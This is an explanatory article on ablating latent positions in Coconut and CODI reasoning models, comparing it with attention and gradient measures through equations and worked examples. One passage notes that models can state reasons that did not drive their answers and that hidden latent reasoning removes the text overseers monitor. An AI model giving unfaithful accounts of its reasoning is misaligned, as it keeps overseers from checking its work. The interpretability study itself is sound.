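# Ablating single positions in a model's latent reasoning, and why the result can disagree with attention and gradients

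## Latent reasoning models and three ways to say that a position matters

A latent reasoning model is a language model that works through the intermediate steps of a problem in hidden vectors instead of text. Most language models that reason write out a chain of thought, which is a sequence of worked steps, and then answer. A latent reasoning model uses a short run of vectors, usually about six, in place of that text and writes only the answer. Each vector is a latent thought, and its slot in the sequence is a latent position.

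To find out which positions the answer depends on, researchers can overwrite the vector at one position and see whether the answer changes, which is called ablation. They can also look at attention weights or gradients. The three methods often rank the positions differently, and understanding why requires knowing how these models pass information from one position to the next.

### How a transformer moves information between positions

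Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many latent reasoning studies still build on, this vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer updates the vector at every position, so the model has one hidden vector for each position at each layer.

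Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is therefore the only place inside the stack where one position can affect another. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the hidden vector at each position. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then adds together the values, each multiplied by its weight. A position's key affects how much weight the position receives, and its value is the content it passes on. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

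Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens never change earlier keys and values. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. When a latent reasoning model starts to write its answer, it can access its latent thoughts only through the keys and values that each layer computed at the latent positions.

After the last layer, the model turns the current position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes generation as computing a hidden state and then collapsing it into a single token. In a written chain of thought, every piece of reasoning goes through that collapse, and the model has to read the token back in as text before it can build on it.

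### Coconut, CODI and the recurrence they share

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the second step. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A special token after the question switches the model into latent mode. The last hidden state at each position then becomes the input embedding at the next, in place of a word embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, a second special token switches the model back to writing text.

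A model has to learn to use inputs of this kind, and Coconut trains it in stages. Training starts from ordinary written solutions. At stage k, k × c latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, where the researcher chooses c. In an example from Hao and colleagues, John's grass grows half an inch a month, he cuts it from 4 inches back to 2, and each cut costs 100 dollars. The problem is to find what he pays per year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300. With c = 2, the first stage replaces 4 − 2 = 2 with two latent thoughts. By the third stage there are six latent thoughts and one written step. A final stage removes that step as well.

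Training does not require the first two latent thoughts to hold the result of 4 − 2. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, counts only errors in the text that comes after the latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective encourages a latent thought to help predict the remaining text, not to compress the step it replaced.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages and used self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. In the teacher task the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. In the student task it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. The total loss has three weighted parts:

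$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

The first two measure errors in the text that the model should produce in each task. The third ties the tasks together at a single token, the one just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). With M layers, and with $h^l$ for the hidden vector at that token in layer l, it is

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}} \right|$$

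The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so this term moves the student's vectors toward the teacher's without changing the teacher's. Shen and colleagues also cut the last reasoning step from the teacher's text, because otherwise the teacher could copy the final number from it, and its hidden vectors would carry less of the reasoning. CODI matches the vectors after the latent thoughts have ended, so it also sets no target for any individual thought. Under both methods, each position's role develops during training, and researchers have to identify it afterwards.

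One pair of equations describes how both models run. In the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, slightly simplified, it is

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here x is the question, including the token that opens latent mode, and $e_t$ is the vector that enters latent position t. F is the whole transformer, which returns the last hidden state at the most recent position. The function g is the identity in Coconut, which feeds the state back unchanged. In CODI, g is a learned projection consisting of a two-layer network followed by a normalisation step. The process starts with $h_0 = F(x)$, which gives the first latent thought, $e_1$.

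The indices often cause confusion, because "the third latent vector" in one study may be the second or the fourth in another. With six latent positions, the model feeds the vectors $h_0$ to $h_5$ back in as $e_1$ to $e_6$, and the sixth position produces one more state, $h_6$, that is never fed back. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues therefore count seven latent vectors for six iterations in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* Below, latent thought t always means $e_t$, the input at latent position t.

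Because of the recurrence, a latent thought can affect the answer in two ways. Later positions, including those where the model writes the answer, can attend to the keys and values at position $t$. The latent thought also helps determine $h_t$, which becomes the next latent thought, and so on down the chain. The sixth latent thought can affect the answer only in the first way, because it is the last in the chain.

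### A control without the feedback

Hao and colleagues also trained a variant called "pause as thought". It keeps Coconut's staged curriculum and layout, but fills the latent positions with fixed learned tokens instead of feeding hidden states back in. Aswal and colleagues use the same design as a control for the recurrence. If pause-as-thought and Coconut show the same pattern, that pattern does not depend on the feedback.

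The latent positions in such a model still carry information about the question. Their input is the same for every problem, but each position attends to the question from the first layer on, so its hidden vectors come to differ between problems, as do the keys and values that later positions read. Pause-as-thought has less sequential depth than Coconut, however. A Coconut model on GPT-2 small runs its 12 layers once for each of the six latent thoughts and once more for the answer, so the chain from the question to the first answer token can be up to 84 layers long. Pause-as-thought processes all its latent positions in parallel, so its chain is 12 layers long.

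Some other latent reasoning models loop over their layers without adding positions to the sequence. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) calls these models depth-based. It calls Coconut and CODI width-based because each latent thought occupies its own position, which later positions can attend to. Ablating a single latent position makes sense only for width-based models.

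### The models and the two tasks

The models in this literature are small. Aswal and colleagues, like Dilgren and Wiegreffe, use GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model of about one billion parameters. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, add the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All of these studies use six latent positions, which is the usual number, though *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) includes Coconut models with up to 21.

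Two tasks come up often. The first, GSM8K, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems like the one about John's lawn, with 1,319 problems in its test set. The models usually train on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version with about 385,000 problems generated with GPT-4 and reasoning written only as equations. The answer is a number that the model normally has to compute, because it seldom appears in the question.

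ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for the Coconut paper, is a set of search problems. Each question lists statements about made-up categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and then asks which of two categories someone belongs to. One question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, so Tom is a lempus. The statements form a graph of 23 nodes and 36 links on average, and the shortest path to the right answer takes about four steps, so most of the links are not on that path. The question names both candidate answers, so a model that guesses between them will be right half the time.

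Researchers generally train a separate model for each task. Aswal and colleagues point out that differences between tasks may therefore come partly from the training rather than the tasks themselves.

### Three questions about a position

When a model reasons in writing, a person can read the steps. The text is an imperfect record, since a model can write down reasons that did not drive its answer, but Aswal and colleagues argue that overseers can still monitor it for harmful behaviour. Cywinski and colleagues count such monitoring among the best safety techniques now available. Latent thoughts are vectors, so there is no text to read. To check how the model reached its answer, an auditor first needs some measure of importance to decide which vectors to examine. With a bad measure, the auditor could examine a position that has no bearing on the answer and miss the one that does.

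One way a position can matter is that the model attends to it. Attention weights measure this directly, as the share of attention that goes to each latent position from the position where the model begins its answer. Aswal and colleagues average the weights over all layers and heads, while *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), which proposes another way to build latent thoughts, uses only the last layer and treats a larger share as a sign that the model draws on the information there. The measurement takes one ordinary run, with no intervention on the model. But a weight only measures how strongly a position's value vector contributes to the mix, not what the vector contains.

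Gradients instead measure how far the output would move if the latent thought changed very slightly. They give a slope for each of the vector's roughly 768 dimensions. This is possible because a latent thought, unlike a word, can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The gradient includes both routes to the answer, through the keys and values at the position and through the chain of later latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each latent thought to find the directions in which the model is most sensitive. But a slope is accurate only near the point where it is computed, so the output may barely respond to a small change in the vector and still change completely after a large one.

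Ablation makes the large change directly. Li and colleagues treat each latent thought as a variable they can set: they overwrite one, let the model recompute everything that depends on it, and compare the new answer with the old. Of the three methods, only ablation shows what the model does without the original vector. The position cannot be left empty, because a transformer computes keys and values from whatever vector is there, even a vector of zeros. The researcher therefore has to choose a replacement, and the comparison is always between the original latent thought and that particular replacement.

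## What it means to ablate one latent position

Li and colleagues describe a latent reasoning model as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable in terms of the ones it depends on. To ablate a latent thought, they set its value by hand and leave the other equations as they were. The usual notation for this is

$$\text{do}(h_t := r)$$

where r is the replacement value. Their $h_t$ is the vector that enters latent position t, so it is the same vector as $e_t$ in the equations above.

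### The basic procedure

For one problem and one position, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model normally, and record the latent thoughts $e_1, \ldots, e_6$ and the answer $y$.
2. Run it again on the same question as far as position t. The thoughts before t come out the same as in the first run.
3. Write r into position t in place of $e_t$.
4. Let the model carry on. It computes a new hidden state from r, feeds that back as the next latent thought, and continues to the last position.
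5. Decode the new answer and compare it with $y$.

With a tilde for anything that the overwrite has changed, the fourth step is

$$\tilde e_{t+1} = g(F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1}, r)), \qquad \tilde e_{t+2} = g(F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1}, r, \tilde e_{t+1}))$$

and so on. Suppose the problem is the one about John's lawn and the researcher overwrites the third thought. The first two thoughts stay as they were, the model recomputes the fourth, fifth and sixth, and then it writes a number. If it wrote 300 the first time and writes something else now, the answer has flipped.

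Both runs have to be deterministic, or the answer could change by chance. Li and colleagues avoid random sampling where they can and otherwise fix the random seed. They then repeat the comparison on N problems and report the flip rate at position t:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } \tilde y^{(t)} \neq y}{N}$$

Here $\tilde y^{(t)}$ is the model's answer after the overwrite at position $t$, and $y$ is its original answer, which may be wrong.

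Li and colleagues set r to the zero vector in their main experiments, but the same procedure allows other replacement values. The procedure involves several other choices, which papers reporting an "ablation" make differently.

### Where the overwrite happens

In CODI, a hidden state passes through the projection g before it becomes the next latent thought, and a researcher can overwrite the vector before or after that projection. Zero ablation after the projection gives the transformer a zero vector, but zero ablation before it gives the transformer g(0), which is generally not zero. g's two-layer network maps the zero input to a fixed vector, and the normalisation step rescales that vector to roughly the size of an ordinary latent thought. In Coconut the two ablations are identical, because g leaves the vector unchanged.

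Another choice is how many layers to overwrite. Replacing $e_t$ changes only what enters the bottom layer. Position t still attends to the question and the earlier thoughts, so its hidden vectors pick up information about the problem again, as they do in pause-as-thought. By the upper layers, the keys and values at that position may contain much of the information that the replacement was meant to remove. Overwriting the hidden vector at every layer removes this too. Cywinski and colleagues tried both versions at the fifth latent position of a CODI model, using vectors taken from problems with a different intermediate result. In both cases, the model gave the answer that fitted the new intermediate result much more often than with a random vector in the same place.

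A third possibility is to edit the key-value cache, which can have quite different effects from editing a hidden state. By the time the model has computed $h_t$, the last hidden state at position t, it has already stored that position's keys and values, so overwriting $h_t$ changes only the next latent thought. No latent thought follows the sixth position, so overwriting $h_6$ does nothing, but editing that position's cached keys and values can still change the answer.

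This difference appeared in a series of informal experiments on CODI, posted to a forum in 2026. The experimenter subtracted the average vector at one latent position from the average at another and added the result to the model's states. When it was added to the hidden states, the change could reach the cache only after another latent step, and the results resembled those from random vectors. Adding differences directly to the cached keys and values did change accuracy, and sometimes raised it.

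Keys and values can also differ in how much of an effect they transmit. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines how a language model chooses between numbers that are all valid answers. A small edit inside a feed-forward layer, made just before the answer, changed the model's choice from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with the same digit, so the edit had to affect the second digit through the cache. Replacing only the cached values reproduced about 54% of the edit's effect, and replacing only the keys reproduced about 14%. These figures come from a model without latent thoughts, but the cache works the same way in Coconut and CODI.

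### Recomputing the later thoughts or holding them fixed

In the basic procedure the model recomputes every thought after position t. The result is the total effect of the overwrite, through all routes at once. The alternative is to put the original later thoughts back in, which gives the direct effect. Let $A(e_1, \ldots, e_6)$ be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the original answer. Then

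$$\text{total effect} = A(e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1}, r, \tilde e_{t+1}, \ldots, \tilde e_6) - A(e_1, \ldots, e_6)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = A(e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1}, r, e_{t+1}, \ldots, e_6) - A(e_1, \ldots, e_6)$$

The total and direct effects are equal for the sixth thought but can differ greatly for earlier ones. Suppose the third thought holds an intermediate result, the fourth is computed from it, and everything later depends only on the fourth. Overwriting the third thought then has a large total effect and no direct effect. An auditor would measure the total effect to learn whether the model's reasoning went through the third thought. The direct effect is more useful for finding where the model gets its information when it writes the answer.

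Li and colleagues' flip rates are total effects, because their equations overwrite one state and then let the later values change, keeping only the rules for computing them fixed. They write that they overwrite the state "while keeping downstream computation unchanged", which could suggest a direct effect.

The direct effect also has two versions. In the first, the researcher fixes only the later latent thoughts. The later positions still attend to position t inside the transformer, so their keys and values change and carry some of its influence to the answer. In the second, the researcher also fixes the keys and values at the later positions, so position t can affect the answer only through the answer tokens' own attention to it. In pause-as-thought, the inputs at the latent positions are always fixed, so the total effect and the first version of the direct effect are the same.

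An experiment on ordinary language models in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) shows why later positions may need to be recomputed after an edit. After a model had processed a prompt, the experiment changed one field by editing only that field's cached keys and values. When the model answered without written reasoning, its decision did not follow the edit, because later positions had already stored information from the old value. The decision did follow the edit once the model recomputed those positions. Editing the cache at a single latent position could likewise leave the answer unchanged, even if the answer originally depended on what was there.

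Holding later thoughts fixed also has a drawback, because it creates a sequence that the model would never produce by itself. In $e_1, e_2, r, e_4, e_5, e_6$, the third thought has been replaced, but the model computed the later thoughts from the original one.

### Deleting, masking and truncating

Overwriting keeps all six positions, while deletion removes one and moves every later token one place earlier. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each input according to its place in the sequence, so the move alone changes the later inputs. *The Weight of Silence* controls for this by removing all the latent thoughts from a chess-playing model, with and without padding that restores the original length. For the model after reinforcement learning, both versions caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance in a large sample, so the shift in position cannot fully explain the drop.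 Overwriting the same thoughts in this model with exact zeros did much more damage, leaving only 9% of its moves legal, compared with 61% normally.

Deleting latents can also wrongly suggest that they contain the reasoning for each problem. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, examined RoT, a model that learns its latent vectors from images of written solutions. Deleting all the latents reduced accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with latents from another problem left it at 0.42, and replacing them with a constant left it at 0.43. The model needed something in those positions, but accuracy hardly depended on whether it came from the same problem.

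Masking leaves the vector in place but stops other positions from attending to it. The researcher sets their attention scores for that position to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero, and the remaining weights rescale to add up to 1. A mask can also block only some positions. If it blocks only the answer tokens from attending to position t, later latent thoughts can still use t, so the experiment tests only the direct route from t to the answer.

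In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used masks of this kind on a small three-layer CODI model. Its task was to take a number, multiply it by the next input, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. When they blocked attention from the answer position to all six latent positions and the special tokens on either side, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then unblocked one source at a time, and any one of the first four latent positions restored most of the accuracy. This test differs from blocking one position at a time because it measures what a position can do when the other latent positions are unavailable.

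A small numerical example shows how overwriting and masking can disagree. Suppose that one attention head looks at three latent positions, and that each value is a single number instead of a vector. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values are 1, 5 and 8. The output, or score, is the weighted sum:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.9$$

Setting one value to zero removes that position's term from the sum. Masking the position also rescales the other two weights. Masking position 1, for example, changes the weights of positions 2 and 3 from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, so the score becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.75.

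| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Score after zeroing the value | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Change in score | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Score after masking the position | 5.75 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Change in score | +2.85 | −0.90 | −0.57 |

Position 1 has the smallest effect under zeroing and the largest under masking, and the sign is different. With w for a position's weight, v for its value and S for the original score, zeroing changes the score by −wv, while masking changes it by

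$$\frac{w\,(S - v)}{1 - w}$$

Zeroing compares the value with 0, and masking compares it with the average the head was already computing. The value at position 1 is below that average, so the score rises when the position is masked. Both results are correct because the two operations replace what they remove with different things.

The example is much simpler than a real model, with one head, one layer, and no position feeding into another. It also zeroes the value directly, which is equivalent to editing the cache. Zeroing the latent thought itself would also change the key, and therefore the attention weights.

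Unlike the other operations, truncation removes a position and all those after it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe truncate by inserting the end-of-thought token early, so that the model has to answer after ℓ latent thoughts instead of six. They report the first match, which is the smallest ℓ at which the model gives the same answer as with all six thoughts, and the stable match, which is the smallest ℓ from which the answer no longer changes. If the model answers 12, 40, 300, 40, 300, 300 and 300 as ℓ goes from 0 to 6, the first match is at 2 and the stable match is at 4.

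Li and colleagues also truncate, but they look for the earliest step at which the answer is correct and plot the share of problems solved at or before step k. A problem that the model gets right at step 2 and wrong at step 3 still counts as solved at step 3, so the curve never falls and can lie above the model's actual accuracy.

Truncation can show how many latent thoughts a model needs, but it does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Stopping after the third thought removes the fourth, fifth and sixth together. Comparing this with a run that stops after the fourth does not isolate the fourth either, because in a normal run that thought also feeds into the fifth and sixth. Early stopping also departs from the training of a model that always used six thoughts, but this does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The CODI model that Cywinski and colleagues trained with six thoughts was most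 accurate with five.

### Measuring the change in the output

The simplest measure is accuracy with and without the ablation. It can hide most of what happened. Suppose a model solves 40 problems out of 100. After an ablation it gets 10 of those wrong, gets 8 others right for the first time, and gives a different wrong answer on 6 more. Accuracy has fallen from 40% to 38%, but 24 answers have changed, so the flip rate is 24%. In general,

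$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{a - b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a + b + c}{N}$$

where a is the number of answers that go from right to wrong, b the number that go from wrong to right, and c the number that go from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy drop. On GSM8K the gap can be wide, because a wrong number can turn into many other wrong numbers. On ProsQA, where the question names only two candidates, c is zero as long as the model picks one of them.

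An intervention can also flip answers while making the target answer more likely. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates alongside changes in the target answer's log-probability. Removing all the latent thoughts flipped 10.7% of answers and lowered that log-probability by 0.15. Turning an early latent thought slightly towards a direction that favours the answer flipped 21.5% and raised the log-probability by 0.85. Judged by flip rate alone, the second intervention would look about twice as harmful as the first, even though it helped.

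Both accuracy and the flip rate depend only on the answer that the model finally writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With P for the original distribution over tokens v and Q for the distribution after the ablation, it is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose there are two possible answers. An ablation that lowers the probability of the preferred one from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the answer unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips even though the divergence is below 0.001. A position can therefore have a high flip rate because ablating it changes the probabilities a lot, or because the top answers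 were nearly tied on many problems and a small change was enough to flip them.

When an answer has several tokens, Li and colleagues average the divergence over the tokens of the correct answer. They feed the model those tokens regardless of what it would have written (teacher forcing), because otherwise a difference in the first token would change the context for all the later ones. They also measure the divergence at intermediate latent positions, which shows how much overwriting one position affects the output at each later one.

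The recovery score reverses the experiment. Instead of damaging one position in a normal run, the researcher restores one position in a damaged run. The version that Aswal and colleagues use needs three runs:

- a clean run on the original problem;
- a corrupted run on a partner problem with a different answer;
- a patched run, which repeats the corrupted run but inserts the hidden vector from the clean run at one layer and one position.

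They measure how far the second and third runs are from the clean one, averaging the KL divergence over the answer and skipping fixed wording such as "The answer is:". The score is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

If the divergence is 2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the recovery score is 0.25. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the original output, 0 means it has no benefit, and a negative score means it moves the output further from the original.

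A high recovery score shows that the vector at that position is enough by itself to recover the answer, at least partly. A high flip rate shows that the model does worse, or at least answers differently, without that vector. A position can have either property without the other. For example, if two positions hold the same information, restoring one may be enough to recover the answer, while overwriting one may change nothing because the other still holds the information.

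The recovery score also depends on what differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Liang and Pan used an arithmetic task with three inputs and counted how often a patch restored the correct answer. When they corrupted the second input, patching the first latent position recovered around 80% of answers. When they corrupted the third, patching the latent positions recovered none, because the model took that input directly from the question. A low score at a latent position may therefore mean only that the corruption changed something the model never passes through its latent thoughts.

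## What each replacement value removes

An average over problems makes it easier to see what an ablation takes away. Write $e_t(x)$ for the latent thought at position t on problem x, $\mu_t$ for its average over many problems, and $\delta_t(x)$ for the deviation from that average:

$$e_t(x) = \mu_t + \delta_t(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses the same split for the outputs of attention heads. The average can include a signal for which step the model has reached, or just the size and direction that later layers were trained to receive at that position. Anything specific to the problem has to be in the deviation. If the second thought on the lawn problem encodes the 4 months between cuts, that 4 can only come from $\delta_2(x)$, because $\mu_2$ is the same for every problem.

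### The replacement values

Zero ablation writes the zero vector, which removes both the average $\mu_t$ and the deviation $\delta_t(x)$. Mean ablation writes $\mu_t$, so it removes only the deviation. Resample ablation writes the thought from another problem, $e_t(x') = \mu_t + \delta_t(x')$, which keeps the average and replaces the deviation with the other problem's.

Mean ablation can use a step-specific mean or a global one. The step-specific mean is the $\mu_t$ above, averaged over problems separately for each latent position. The global mean, $\bar\mu$, averages over positions as well as problems, so using it also removes $\mu_t - \bar\mu$, the part that distinguishes one step from another. If the global mean does much more damage than the step-specific mean, the model probably relies on some feature of that position that is the same across problems.

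The mean also depends on which problems are averaged. If nine in ten have the same answer, the mean will lean towards that answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ablated single token positions in ordinary language models using a separate mean for each layer. They computed these means on a balanced set of examples.

Adding noise to the original thought partly obscures both parts without removing either. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation because the new value still depends on the problem. In a total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the problem, such as zero, a mean, or a thought from a randomly chosen problem. If the other problem is instead chosen to match the original in most respects, resampling is also a partial ablation, because the replacement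 carries some of the same information.

Norm-matched noise is a random vector with the same length as the original. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, with a cosine usually within 0.05 of zero, so the replacement keeps little of the average or the deviation beyond the length of their sum. That length can differ between problems, so this is strictly a partial ablation too. Using the average length for all problems would make it total.

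| Replacement | Vector written at position t | Average $\mu_t$ | Deviation $\delta_t(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | removed | removed |
| Step-specific mean | $\mu_t$ | kept | removed |
| Global mean | $\bar\mu$ | only the part common to all positions kept | removed |
| Resample | $\mu_t + \delta_t(x')$ | kept | swapped for another problem's |
| Added noise | $\mu_t + \delta_t(x) + \text{noise}$ | kept, blurred | kept, blurred |
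| Norm-matched noise | random direction, length of $e_t(x)$ | removed | removed, except for the length |
| Optimal constant | the constant with the lowest loss | replaced by that constant | removed |

### The three-position example with averages

Suppose the values in the three-position example average 1, 4 and 1 over many problems, so the deviations on this problem are 0, 1 and 7. Another problem, used for resampling, has the values 3, 4 and 0. With the weights held fixed, overwriting each value changes the original score of 2.9 as follows.

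| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value on this problem | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Average over problems | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Change with zero | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Change with the step-specific mean | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Change with the global mean (2) | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Change with the other problem's value | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Position 2 matters most under zero ablation, position 3 under mean ablation, and position 1 under this particular resampling. Setting position 2 to zero lowers the score by 1.5, of which 1.2 comes from removing the average value and 0.3 from removing what is specific to this problem. Mean ablation of position 1 has no effect here because its value on this problem equals the average. On another problem the effect could be large, given the position's high attention weight.

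A single resample depends heavily on which problem supplies the value, so researchers need to average over many. Averaging the signed changes gives the same result as mean ablation, because the score in this example is linear in each value. The typical size of the change is still larger. For a position with weight w, average value μ and variance σ² across problems, the mean squared change is

$$\text{zero: } w^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2), \qquad \text{mean: } w^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2w^2\sigma^2$$

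Resample ablation changes the value by twice as much as mean ablation, measured by average squared change, because both the removed and inserted values vary. Zero ablation makes the largest change of the three when the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. A position whose value never varied would have no effect under mean or resample ablation, but could have a large one under zero ablation.

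### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 as a way of settling which constant to use. They choose the one that keeps the model's output as close as possible to normal. Applied to a latent thought, with M(x) for the normal output, $M(x;\, e_t := a)$ for the output after the overwrite and L for a loss that compares them, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x;\, e_t := a),\, M(x)\big)$$

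No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant replacement. A total ablation draws its replacement value independently of the problem, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

The argument for this choice is that an overwrite can do harm in two ways. It deletes information the model needed, which Li and Janson call deletion, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, a thought from another problem might lead the model to answer that problem, or it might contradict the question so badly that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. All total ablations delete the same information about the problem, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

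They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and stop where the model must supply one of the names. In one, Mary and John visit a store and Mary gives someone an apple, and the model correctly continues with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. On this account, about nine tenths of what zero ablation measured was spoofing. The figures also suggest that the loss under resample ablation was nearly twice that under mean ablation. This is close to the factor of two in the linear example, though the figures are medians over components of a model that is far from linear.

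Finding the constant takes some computation. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same approach, with up to 1,000 steps and an early stop if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. For a single unit, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula from a quadratic approximation to the loss. With $A_s$ for the unit's activation on example s, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ for the slope and curvature of the loss there, it is

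$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

The first term is an average that gives more weight to examples where the loss is more sharply curved. The second term corrects for any overall slope. If the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel, the best constant is the ordinary mean.

A model may normally use a position even if optimal ablation there has only a small effect. The optimal constant need not resemble a real latent thought, and it might work by pushing the model towards a fallback it seldom uses. Optimal ablation measures the minimum damage from losing the position's information, which can be well below what the position contributes in a normal run.

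### What happens to a zero input

The effect of a zero latent thought depends on the model's architecture, and is easiest to follow in a model such as Llama-3.2, which has no biases (constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights) and uses RMS normalisation before each attention step and feed-forward network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the formula for this normalisation. For entry i of a vector x it is

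$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{\gamma_i x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}}$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared entries, $\gamma_i$ is a learned scaling factor, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A zero vector stays zero. With no biases, its query, key and value at the first layer are zero too. Llama marks a token's place by rotating queries and keys, which leaves a zero vector unchanged.

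Suppose there are 60 tokens before the latent thoughts and the researcher writes zeros into the third latent position.

1. The zero query gives every key a score of 0. Equal scores become equal weights, so the position attends uniformly to the 60 tokens, the two earlier thoughts and itself, with a weight of 1/63 for each.
2. The attention step returns the plain average of those 63 values, after multiplying it by a weight matrix. The position's own value is zero, and about 95% of the weight is on the 60 tokens.
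3. The layer adds this result to the zero vector, so the position now contains a crude average of the context.
4. The next normalisation scales that average up to the usual size, unless it is so small that ε dominates. The feed-forward network therefore receives an input of ordinary strength.
5. From the second layer on, the position has a nonzero query and can attend selectively to the question and the earlier thoughts.

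Each layer adds its output to the latent thought in the residual stream. Zero ablation removes the latent thought from this sum, leaving only what the layers add.

Later positions still attend to the zero input. At the first layer, its key gives a score of 0, which produces a positive attention weight, possibly a large one if the other scores are negative. Its value adds nothing, so attention to it reduces the contribution from other positions. At higher layers, its keys and values come from the rebuilt vector.

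GPT-2 is different because it adds a learned position embedding to every input. When the latent thought is zero, the first layer receives the position embedding alone. GPT-2's layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias, and its attention layers have biases too. The query is therefore not zero, and attention is generally not uniform. The input depends only on the position's place in the sequence, much as in a pause-as-thought model, which learns to use its fixed inputs during training. A Coconut model is not trained on bare position embeddings. Zero ablation is therefore a different intervention in GPT-2 than in Llama, which could partly explain a difference in their flip rates.

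Normalisation can also distort the measured effect when researchers zero a model component's output. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that removing components shrinks the final hidden vector, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates every token's raw score. The target token's score can then rise even though the removal harmed the prediction. Oskin instead measures the gap between the target's score and its strongest competitor's, because a shift that affects both scores equally cancels out.

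### The off-distribution objection

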